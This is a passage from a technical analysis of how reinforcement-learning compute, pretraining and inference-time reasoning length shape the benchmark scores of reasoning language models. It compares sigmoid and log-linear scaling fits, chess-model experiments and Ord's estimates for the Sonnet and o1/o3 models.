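| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Rollouts up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |

After 5,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curve for the standard run has reached 79% of its total gain, while the curve for the run with longer rollouts has reached 18%. Anyone who compared the two runs at that point would prefer the standard settings, even though the run with longer rollouts has the higher ceiling.

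Other choices mainly changed how fast the run approached its ceiling. They included the schedule for generating and training, how the loss is averaged over rollouts, and how the algorithm normalizes advantages. In their slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Khatri and colleagues said that training for longer cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

The division is less clear than the slides suggest. In the original comparison, permanently dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time also raised the ceiling, although the slides list the data curriculum under efficiency. In a second set of experiments, Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the variants reached the same ceiling to within 0.02 and differed mostly in speed. When the researchers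 refitted the curves with a common ceiling, for example, B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO.

So the nine-point gain from 32-bit arithmetic depends on the rest of the recipe, because it corrects a weakness that matters much more in a fragile recipe than in a robust one. On the 8-billion-parameter model, ScaleRL did about as well without it, but on Scout it still helped. The ceilings of 0.52 and 0.61 are also less reliable than the later figures, because they are extrapolated from short runs. Most of the early comparisons lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, since the baseline recipe became unstable beyond that.

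Some recipes never settle at a ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues trained their model with a recipe based on DeepSeek's, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The cause appeared to be rollouts that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. When these made up 10–15% of rollouts at the standard batch size, performance typically fell and didn't recover without intervention. A sigmoid can only rise or level off, so it can't describe such a run. With ScaleRL, the share of rollouts cut off this way stayed below 5% for most of the 8-billion-parameter model's training.

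Training data can matter as much as the algorithm. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, and in a separate run on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both runs lasted 200 steps with the same number of rollouts per step. On the 2024 AIME, the model's score rose from 14.3% to 33.1% in the first run and to 46.2% in the second. That 13-point gap is large given that coding problems made up only about a tenth of the data in the second run, though chance may account for some of it because each mixture had only one run.

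A recipe that works best on one model may lose its advantage on another. Chen and colleagues applied the main elements of ScaleRL to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very weak model with half a billion parameters. The model scored 19.1% on 54 competition problems, compared with 16.7% using DeepSeek's algorithm and 20.2% using a third method. These differences are about as large as the measurement error. Their own method reached 40.7%, but it also gave the model several written solutions to each problem in supervised fine-tuning, so the improvement didn't come from reinforcement learning alone.

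Two developers could therefore start from the same base model, use the same RL compute and get quite different scores. If one developer's recipe has a ceiling of 0.52 and the other's has a ceiling of 0.61, the first developer can't reach 0.61 by using more compute on the same recipe. The slope for RL compute in a two-input curve reflects the recipe as well as the amount of compute, so an estimate from one developer's models may be wrong for another's.

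### The log-linear alternative

Several groups describe their results with a simpler formula, in which the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + c × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here c is the slope per tenfold increase in compute, and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. Like the two-input curve, the line has no ceiling.

Over a limited range, though, the two formulas give almost the same predictions. If q is the share of the total gain a run has made, the sigmoid's slope is proportional to q × (1 − q). That product is 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.19 when q is one quarter or three quarters, so the middle half of the climb is close to straight. In Khatri and colleagues' longest run, the middle half spans about 5,700 to 20,800 GPU-hours, less than a fourfold increase in compute.

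Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, provide the broadest set of experiments behind the simpler family of curves. They carried out 63 reinforcement-learning runs on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and tested them on 500 held-out mathematics problems. They call their law log-linear, but it takes the logarithm of both quantities:

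log L = −k × log C + E

L is the error rate, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and k and E are constants for a given model. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by the same factor. If k were 0.1, the factor would be 0.79, and two tenfold increases would reduce an error rate of 60% to 48% and then to 38%. Each increase gains fewer percentage points than the last, and the formula implies that accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows.

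Tan and colleagues' law fitted with an R² above 0.99, and they could predict the rest of a run from its early steps. The same form also fitted runs on Meta's Llama 3 models. But the largest Qwen model peaked at about 59% on the held-out problems and the largest Llama model at about 50%, so none of the runs came near the perfect score that the law implies. Tan and colleagues say the law holds while performance is rising rapidly. If these models have ceilings like those Khatri and colleagues describe, the runs may have ended too early to show them.

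The gains in Tan and colleagues' experiments were also narrow. Training on mathematics improved scores on several mathematics tests, from easy to very hard, but brought only marginal gains in code and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone raised its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 29.4% to 35.3% but lowered its score on a test of using external tools from 30.9% to 22.7%. More RL compute can therefore reduce performance on tasks that the training data doesn't cover.

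Evidence from a commercial developer is more limited. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement of a reasoning model, reports log-linear growth in the share of training problems solved in one attempt and the share solved in at least one of 16 attempts. The model may have partly memorized those problems. Meta reports that accuracy also rose smoothly on a separate set of tasks, but does not call that rise log-linear.

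Meta measures RL compute in training steps, but a step doesn't always take the same amount of computation. Meta penalized Muse Spark for long thinking, and on tests such as the AIME the model's reasoning first got longer, then much shorter, then longer again. If rollouts in training followed the same pattern, the compute per step changed too. A trend that is straight when plotted against the logarithm of steps may then bend when plotted against the logarithm of FLOP.

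### How far the curves can be trusted

Cheng and colleagues compared the two formulas by fitting each to the first 200 steps of both Qwen3-14B runs, then continuing the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours. They tested the model on three sets of mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench and ACPBench, a planning benchmark. Unlike the other two groups, they used public benchmarks instead of held-out training problems, so their results are closer to what an outside analyst would have.

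Within the fitted range, the two formulas often fit almost equally well. R² ranged from about 0.85 to 0.99 for both on individual benchmarks, and neither was consistently better. Beyond that range, both predicted the mathematics scores and the five-benchmark average well up to about twice the fitted compute, but they predicted coding and planning less reliably. Which formula was better also depended on the run. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added code leveled off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

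A twofold extrapolation is too short to settle the matter. For the mathematics-only run, the published coefficients give these predictions on the 2024 AIME:

| RL compute | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 GPU-hours, about the end of the fitted range | 33% | 34% |
| 8,000 GPU-hours | 35% | 38% |
| 40,000 GPU-hours | 36% | 47% |

The formulas' predictions differ by about three points at twice the fitted compute, or one of the test's 30 problems, and by 11 points at ten times the fitted compute. The step from o1 to o3 was apparently a tenfold increase in compute, so forecasts for new models depend on the range where the formulas are untested.

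Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why both formulas fit. In their account, the model solves a problem by first selecting a strategy and then carrying it out. If training has finished improving the second step and now only makes valid strategies more likely, both the sigmoid and the straight line approximate the score over a limited range, with an error that shrinks roughly with the square of the range. The proof assumes a single training problem and makes several other simplifications, so it is little help in predicting when a real run will level off. But because both formulas can fit a short range closely, such a fit is weak evidence for either one.

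The fitted slopes also depend on the data mixture. With the same base model and algorithm, the slope on the 2024 AIME, converted to points per tenfold increase in compute, was 13 for the mathematics-only run and 22 for the run with added code. Cheng and colleagues warn that these slopes describe the fitted range and may not hold beyond it.

### Why early scores can't reveal the ceiling

Even if the sigmoid is the right formula, scores from early in a run may be compatible with very different ceilings. Consider two hypothetical runs, both with B = 0.5. In the first, the largest possible gain is 0.3 and C_mid is 100. In the second, the largest possible gain is 0.6 and C_mid is 400:

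gain₁ = 0.3 / (1 + (100/C)^0.5)

gain₂ = 0.6 / (1 + (400/C)^0.5)

| RL compute (C) | Gain, first run | Gain, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| 1,000 | 0.228 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 0.273 | 0.500 |

At C = 1, the runs differ by about 0.1 percentage points. That is less than the random error of about 0.4 points that the sampling of answers alone can cause in Khatri and colleagues' test, which uses 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems. At C = 10,000, the second run has gained almost twice as much as the first.

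The reason is that when C is far below C_mid, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to

gain ≈ (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B

The early scores then depend on the possible gain and C_mid only through the ratio (A − R₀) / C_mid^B, which is 0.03 for both runs (0.3/10 and 0.6/20). Testing the model more often in this region doesn't help much, because the two curves are nearly identical there. A real analysis is harder because B is also unknown, and a wrong value of B can offset errors in the other constants.

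The experiments show the same problem. When Khatri and colleagues extrapolated from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours with ScaleRL, the fitted data already covered about 90% of the total gain. The curve had visibly begun to flatten, so their fitted ceilings were stable. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics-only run, the curve on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, had not begun to flatten. The fitted C_mid lay near the end of the data, and the fitted ceiling went to 1.000, the highest value the procedure allowed.

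The results on LiveCodeBench were even less informative. The mathematics-only run again had a fitted ceiling of 1.000, although the model solved only about 35% of the problems, and its C_mid was more than a million GPU-hours. For the run with added code, the same scores gave a ceiling of 0.485 when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in steps. They conclude that their fitted values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

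C_mid comes from the same fit as the ceiling, so an analyst can't avoid the problem by first checking whether a run has passed its midpoint. A fit that overestimates the ceiling will usually overestimate C_mid too, making the run seem to have more room for improvement than it does. The analyst can tell a low ceiling from a high one only with scores from the flattening part of the curve, and by then the model has made most of the gain the analyst wanted to predict.

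## How pretraining changes the return to reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning (RL) curve describes one base model, so an analyst comparing several models also needs to know how the curve changes with the base model. The simplest two-input curve assumes that RL produces the same gain for every base model.

Experiments on ready-made base models already count against this. In the law that Tan and colleagues fitted to Qwen2.5 models, the exponent k, which sets how fast errors fall as RL compute grows, depends on the number of parameters N:

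k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

A model with N₀ parameters learns at half the limiting rate K_max. Larger models learn faster, but the gains from size become small beyond 32 billion parameters. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of how to divide the compute used to generate rollouts, likewise reports that RL scaling depends on how the base model and the training problems interact, as well as on total compute.

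Tan and colleagues could choose among models of different sizes but couldn't control how much text each was pretrained on. To vary both, researchers have to pretrain many models of their own, which is far too expensive at the scale of commercial systems. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, made this affordable by using chess instead of language.

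### Training chess models from scratch

Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on between 200 million and 52 billion tokens. The models read and write chess moves, each encoded as four tokens. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next token in games that people played on the website Lichess.

They then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles with written-out reasoning, in which possible continuations of the game come before the answer. Finally, they trained the models by reinforcement learning on other puzzles, giving a rollout a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. They ran this last stage on models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), each at several amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations in all. Shen and colleagues counted 10N FLOP per rollout token because they used a reference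 model.

Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to each run's scores against the logarithm of RL compute, because most runs ended well before their scores leveled off and an estimated ceiling would have been unreliable. They then looked for properties of the base model that predicted the line's height and slope.

### The joint law

The result is a single formula for the share of puzzles solved in one attempt:

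R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the base model's pretraining loss on games it hasn't seen, N is its number of parameters, and T is the number of tokens it was pretrained on. C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, which Shen and colleagues set at 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the score at that amount, and g gives how much the score changes with each tenfold increase in RL compute.

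Pretraining enters the formula twice. A lower pretraining loss raises the score at any given amount of RL compute. The rank correlation between loss and score, ignoring its sign, was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL compute and 0.99 at 10²⁰, where 1 would mean that the models' order by loss exactly predicted their order by score. An exponential function of the loss explained 70% of the variation in scores before RL began and 98% at 10²⁰ FLOP. The differences between base models therefore persisted through RL, and scores followed pretraining more closely than before.

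Pretraining also makes the line steeper. The slope had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, and the best fit used model size too:

g(N, T) = a + b_T × log₁₀ T + b_N × log₁₀ N

Shen and colleagues refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time. b_T stayed between 0.016 and 0.019, which means that a base model pretrained on ten times as much text gained 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The effect of model size, b_N, was smaller and much less certain, ranging from 0.004 to 0.014.

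Multiplying g by log₁₀ C_RL gives this law a term containing the product of the two kinds of compute. The simplest two-input curve leaves that term out. In these chess models the term is positive, so more of either kind of compute raises the return to the other.

The law predicted overall scores better than the course of individual runs. Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others. The typical error was 1.0 percentage points when they used the measured pretraining loss, and 1.9 points when they predicted the loss from N and T. In the second case, a flat line at each run's own average would have fit more than half the runs better than the law did, partly because scores hardly rose in many runs.

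Leaving out all the 680-million-parameter runs was a harder test because it required predicting the largest models from smaller ones, as anyone forecasting the next, bigger model must do. The error rose to 4.8 points, about as much as a strong chess model gains from ten times more reinforcement learning.

### How much pretraining a tenfold increase replaces

The published coefficients allow a rough exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. Shen and colleagues fitted f separately at several values of C_ref, using puzzles of intermediate difficulty. For two of them, the results were

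f(L) = 0.0257 + 157.50 × e^(−13.57 L) at 10¹⁹ FLOP of RL compute

f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L) at 10²⁰ FLOP

For a base model with a loss of 0.50, the formulas give a score of 20.4% after 10¹⁹ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 24.2% after 10²⁰. To reach 24.2% with only 10¹⁹ FLOP of it, the developer would need a base model with a loss of about 0.486.

The next step is to convert that drop in loss into pretraining compute. Shen and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to their chess models and got a floor of 0.412, an exponent of 0.401 for model size and one of 0.679 for data. If a developer always splits pretraining compute between size and data in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as

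L − 0.412 ∝ C_pre^(−0.252)

where 0.252 is 0.401 × 0.679 / (0.401 + 0.679). Going from 0.50 to 0.486 reduces the part above the floor from 0.088 to 0.074, which takes (0.088/0.074)^(1/0.252), or about twice the pretraining compute. For this model, then, ten times more reinforcement learning is worth about as much as doubling pretraining. Repeating the calculation for other losses, chosen for illustration, gives different rates:

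| Pretraining loss | Score at 10¹⁹ FLOP of RL | Score at 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Gain in points | Pretraining multiple with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 7.2% | 9.0% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.55 | 11.6% | 14.2% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.50 | 20.4% | 24.2% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.45 | 37.7% | 43.1% | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The gain triples from the weakest base model to the strongest. The multiple also rises, because a model close to the floor has little loss left to remove and further pretraining removes it slowly. The multiple is least reliable in the last row, where moving the floor by its stated margin of 0.009 changes the 3.7 to anything from 2.8 to 6.2. The same shift barely changes the 1.7 in the first row.

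The exchange rate also depends on how much reinforcement learning the model has already had. At a loss of 0.50, increasing reinforcement learning from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP replaces a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining, and the next tenfold increase replaces slightly less. No single rate therefore describes even this small set of chess models.

These multiples don't transfer to language models, because loss in chess falls unusually fast with more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of about 0.34 and 0.28 for language. With those exponents, the same proportional drop in loss as in the first row would take 2.5 times the pretraining compute instead of 1.7 times.

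The calculation does help explain why developers could increase RL compute so quickly at first. If reinforcement learning uses 2% as much compute as pretraining, roughly the upper limit for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, increasing it tenfold adds compute equal to 18% of pretraining. If that replaced even a 1.7-fold increase in pretraining, it would save the 70% that the larger pretraining run would have added. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, another tenfold increase in RL adds nine times the pretraining compute, so it no longer saves compute.

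### Dividing a fixed budget

For someone with a fixed total to spend, the best split is the one where the last FLOP spent on pretraining adds as much as the last FLOP spent on reinforcement learning. With slopes per tenfold of b and c, that happens when b/C_pre equals c/C_RL, so

best RL share = c / (b + c)

In the chess models, the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning grows with the budget, whereas it would stay the same if both slopes were constant. Shen and colleagues used their law to score about 400 ways of splitting each of 260 budgets, for 13 model sizes. The best share rose from about 20% at budgets where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to about 28% at budgets where the 680-million-parameter model was best. The exchange rates above give similar values. A multiple of 1.7 implies c is 0.24 times b, for a share of 19%, and a multiple of 2.0 implies a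 share of 23%.

The measured runs show the same tendency within a single model size. For the 20-million-parameter model, reinforcement learning's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. At low budgets, starting reinforcement learning earlier left more compute for it, but the extra compute didn't make up for the weaker base model.

A developer can choose a share of compute for reinforcement learning that is far from the best one and still score almost as well. With the slopes for a loss of 0.50, using 10% or 40% instead of the optimal 23% lowers the score by only about half a percentage point. Shen and colleagues also found that the score changes little near the optimum, although the range of nearly optimal shares moves up as budgets grow. So even an analyst who is sure that a developer divides its compute sensibly can't infer its RL compute with any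 precision.

### How far the chess results carry

Shen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for text by pretraining a language model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages. They took 14 versions from different points in pretraining, the earliest after 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning on mathematics solutions and up to 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. On 500 held-out problems, versions with a lower pretraining loss scored higher at a given amount of RL compute. The slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens.

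This is good evidence that the effect isn't specific to chess, but it covers one model size and one subject. It can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of a larger model. Shen and colleagues call it early evidence and don't claim that the chess coefficients apply to language.

That caution is reasonable because the chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens, every puzzle has exactly one accepted solution, and the largest model in the reinforcement-learning sweep is tiny by commercial standards. Two details of the fine-tuning may also have distorted the comparison between model sizes. A 200-million-parameter model generated the reasoning examples for every other model, so small models trained on examples from a stronger model and large models on examples from a weaker one. The fine-tuning also left out an intended adjustment for longer texts, and later tests showed that this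 omission hurt small models most.

The straight line is only a local approximation. For the base model with a loss of 0.45, it rises 5.5 points with each tenfold increase, so it would pass 100% after a little more than ten such increases. Actual scores would level off long before then.

The bend can reverse the apparent effect of pretraining. On the easiest puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models soon solved nearly all of them, so they had little to gain from further RL and their fitted slopes were low. But the best-pretrained models had the steepest slopes on harder puzzles. An analyst using a nearly saturated benchmark could conclude that pretraining reduces the return to RL, when it only reduces the room for improvement on that test.

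Other researchers can check much of this because Pre2Post-Chess-RL's public collection, *Chess RL Models*, contains 28 of the trained models, saved at 680 points during their reinforcement learning.

### Sharpening or discovery

Whether these trends continue at much larger scale depends partly on what reinforcement learning does to a model. One view is that it mostly makes the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce, and the other is that it lets the model discover solutions it could not produce before.

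The usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another once in 200 attempts. It averages 25% on a single attempt but almost always solves both problems given 1,024 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the first probability to 90% and reduces the second to zero, the single-attempt average rises to 45%, but pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

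Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* As Shen and colleagues summarize it, base models matched or beat their reinforcement-trained versions when k was large, and Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mainly sharpens abilities the base model already has. The main evidence against this conclusion is *ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, which, according to Cheng and colleagues, found that prolonged reinforcement learning broadened the range of problems a model could solve.

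Cheng and colleagues found both effects in their runs. The most common result was the one Yue and colleagues describe, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training Qwen3-14B on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contest problems, training on mathematics alone and on mathematics plus code moved pass@1024 in opposite directions.

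They also compared the methods the model used before and after training on mathematics, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which looks like sharpening. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those methods weren't necessarily new, because a method the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 44% of the time.

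The chess models allow a more direct test, because the researchers can estimate the probability a model gives to every legal move. If reinforcement learning only sharpened a model evenly, it would be equivalent to raising every probability to the same power, greater than one, and rescaling. For a 50-million-parameter model, the best-fitting power accounted for only 17% of the change after 750 steps.

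The effect of reinforcement learning depended on the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, the model mostly became more confident in correct moves already among its top three. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, and sometimes became more confident in a wrong move. These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger chess models while pass@1 rose. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning.

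Neither kind of evidence establishes whether a solution is strictly new. The chess moves that reinforcement learning made more likely were already possible, though improbable. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can either raise or lower pass@k. The outcome depends mostly on problems the model solves about once in k attempts. A higher pass@1024 could therefore come from sharpening alone.

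How much capability a developer gains from more RL compute depends on whether the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. If reinforcement learning mainly makes solutions the base model already produces more likely, each base model has a ceiling set largely by pretraining. Capability then levels off as RL compute grows, and beyond some point no amount of RL compute can replace more pretraining. If reinforcement learning can keep finding solutions that were previously very rare, capability continues to rise with RL compute, and a developer can make up for weaker pretraining over a much wider range.

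The only direct measurement of ceilings across base models comes from the smallest chess models, which have 20 million parameters. Ten of their runs went far enough to show signs of leveling off. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. Model size and recipe were the same throughout, so better pretraining raised the ceiling, as the sharpening view predicts. This doesn't settle whether that view is right, because a better base model would also produce rare solutions more often and so have more to learn from.

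The shape of the surface also depends on the metric. The chess models' pass@1 scores improve with both kinds of compute, but the larger models' pass@16 scores improve almost entirely with pretraining. Most public benchmarks report something close to pass@1, so they tend to show larger gains from reinforcement learning than pass@16 would.

### Why developers choose the two budgets together

Developers have reason to set their pretraining and reinforcement-learning (RL) budgets together, because better pretraining makes each FLOP of RL more productive, and RL on a weak base model wastes compute. If developers followed the optimal split for chess, both budgets would grow together, with RL's share rising only slowly.

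Model size also links pretraining and RL. A larger model uses more compute for every token it generates or learns from, so a fixed RL budget allows fewer rollouts and updates. In experiments with equal budgets, Wilhelm and Kao found that model size and training method had to be chosen together. Tan and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed a 72-billion-parameter one with the same compute, because the smaller model could complete more training steps.

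The cost of serving users pushes in the same direction. Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip company MatX, made a rough estimate of its effect in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has invested in MatX. Pope started from a rule of thumb that total cost is often lowest when its main parts are about equal. He applied it to pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users:

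6 × N × D_pre ≈ (2 to 6) × N × D_RL ≈ 2 × N × D_serve

D is the number of tokens in each stage, and the middle factor depends on how many rollouts the developer trains on. Model size cancels out. After allowing for the lower efficiency of generating text, Pope concluded that the three token counts should be roughly similar.

He then guessed that a leading model serves 50 million tokens per second for two months before a successor replaces it, or around 200 trillion tokens. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives only 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. On these figures, developers train the model on about a hundred times more text than the rule gives. For the same pretraining compute, the rule would give a model ten times larger, trained on a tenth of the text.

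In the transcript, Patel attributes this to reinforcement learning, but the factor of one hundred comes from the assumed number of tokens served to users. Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for a small model, because each rollout token takes less compute to generate, but it may not be enough by itself. Shen and colleagues left out the compute needed to serve users, and their best chess models used about as much text as the Chinchilla formula recommends, even when a quarter of the compute went to reinforcement learning.

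Pope called his estimate guesswork, and its weakest part is the rule of equal costs. Applied to training alone, that rule would give reinforcement learning half the compute, while the chess law gives it 20–28%. The two agree only if the slopes for pretraining and reinforcement learning are equal.

Still, the direction of the argument is plausible, and it complicates any fit that uses total pretraining compute. Two developers can spend the same amount of compute on pretraining, one on a large model and the other on a small model with much more text. Under the chess law, a model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the text gains 0.3 to 1.5 points more per tenfold increase in RL compute, although its pretraining loss may be worse. An analyst who knows only the total would put both developers at the same point on the pretraining axis and mistake the difference in RL gains for a better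 or worse recipe.

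## Separating the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking

The effect of inference compute, the third input to a reasoning model's score, is hard to separate from the effect of reinforcement-learning (RL) compute because RL also makes the model's answers longer. During R1-Zero's training, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000.

Adding tokens to the two-input curve gives

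K ≈ a + b × log₁₀(C_pre) + c × log₁₀(C_RL) + e × log₁₀(T)

T is the number of tokens the model writes per question, and e is the gain from writing ten times as many. Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute also multiplies T by 10^m. An analyst who leaves T out of the fit will then measure a slope for RL compute of

c + e × m

instead of c. The difference may be large. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* (2025) reports an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning. Taken literally, that makes m equal to 1, and a fit to o1 and o3 that ignores thinking time would credit RL with the whole of e.

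### The same model at different lengths

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimated the effects of training and longer thinking for one pair of models in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He assumed that Anthropic had built its reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6.

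Sonnet 3.7's scores at different token budgets lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of tokens. Ord extended this line down to the number of tokens that Sonnet 3.6 used and measured how far Sonnet 3.6's score fell below it. He counted that gap as the effect of RL at an equal number of tokens. He attributed the rest of the gain, along the line up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, to longer reasoning.

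| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning was about 30 times as long as Sonnet 3.6's answers. The exact shares of the gain attributed to training and to longer reasoning depend on the shape of the line fitted to the scores. Ord notes that a sigmoid would probably fit the lowest Mock AIME scores better, but he found that the gain at equal length was still much smaller than the gain from longer reasoning. If Anthropic improved the model in other ways between the two releases, the effect of RL at equal length is even smaller.

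Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, the source of Ord's data, had suggested a more even split. As Ord recounts, it compared Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7 with thinking turned off, and attributed about half the gain to RL. But even then, Sonnet 3.7's answers were about twice as long as Sonnet 3.6's, so the estimate credited RL with some of the effect of length.

The third column of the table does not show what Sonnet 3.6 would gain from a larger token budget, because a model without RL makes poor use of extra inference. OpenAI's o1 results include a similar comparison, with more attempts instead of longer ones. GPT-4o's AIME score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% when OpenAI took its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem. Most of the gain on Mock AIME therefore needed both the training and the extra tokens, so there is no single correct way to divide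 it between them. The formula above would need another product term to represent this, because e is larger for a model with more RL.

### OpenAI's charts as data

The Sonnet comparison covers the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated what happens as RL compute continues to grow. He used the two AIME charts from OpenAI's o1 announcement and a third from the launch of o3.

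| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, RL compute | 100 times | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1, inference compute | 100 times | about 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 10,000 times | about 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

On these readings, the slope for RL compute is about half the slope for inference compute. To turn the slopes into an exchange rate, suppose that multiplying RL compute by x raises the score as much as multiplying the tokens by y. Then

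c × log₁₀(x) = e × log₁₀(y), so y = x^(c/e)

With c/e equal to one half, y is the square root of x. Ten times the RL compute has the same effect as about three times (√10) as many tokens. Matching a hundredfold increase in tokens takes 10,000 (100²) times the RL compute.

Ord's figure of 10,000 is rounded. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times the RL compute, and at 15.5 points it takes about 7,400 times. The threefold exchange rate is less sensitive to the exact slope and the shape of the curve. With the unrounded slopes, ten times the RL compute has the same effect as 3.3 to 3.5 times the tokens, and with sigmoids drawn through the same endpoints, the range is 3.1 to 3.5.

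Errors in reading the charts matter more. If each of the four endpoints on the o1 charts could be off by three points, c/e could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.72. Ten times the RL compute would then have the same effect as 2.6 to 5.3 times the tokens, which is a tolerable range. But matching a hundredfold increase in tokens would take anywhere from about 600 to 78,000 times the RL compute, because the error is in the exponent.

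OpenAI also did not report how long o1's reasoning was at each point in training, although it tested the model at its maximum thinking setting unless it stated otherwise. If the reasoning got longer as training went on, the slope in the RL chart is c + e × m, which is larger than the effect of training at equal reasoning length. A 1.5-fold increase in reasoning length for each tenfold increase in RL compute would account for about 5 of the 16.5 points.

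For inference compute, there is some evidence beyond o1. Sonnet 3.7 rose from about 20% to 80% on another version of the AIME when it used a hundred times as many tokens, and several OpenAI models followed a similar slope on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Ord mentions other cases where scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly. He expects each of these lines to be the middle of an S-curve. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* adds that one can't tell o1's scaling from brute force by a straight line on a log-x chart.

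Ord's only data on RL compute came from OpenAI's AIME charts, so he tested his rule on charts that plot score against tokens for o1 and o3. If o3 had ten times the RL compute of o1, it should reach the same score with about a third of the tokens, and it did. This is a more direct measurement than comparing slopes because it accounts for response length. However, in his analysis of the Sonnet models, Ord warned that comparing successive released models would include gains from everything else the developer had improved, and so make RL look better than it is. The same problem applies here, since some of o3's advantage could come from better data or a better algorithm.

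The next comparison is weaker. On GPQA Diamond and the coding benchmark SWE-bench, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same score. Ord says this would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times the RL compute of o3. OpenAI has published no such figure, so the comparison is consistent with the pattern but doesn't test it. Ord also suggests that no rival is scaling notably better than OpenAI, because their models are roughly level. This is untested too, since outsiders can't tell how steeply the rivals' scores rise with RL compute without knowing how much the rivals used.

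### From one maths test to a generation of models

Ord's boldest claim converts RL compute into pretraining compute. The argument runs as follows:

- Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute.
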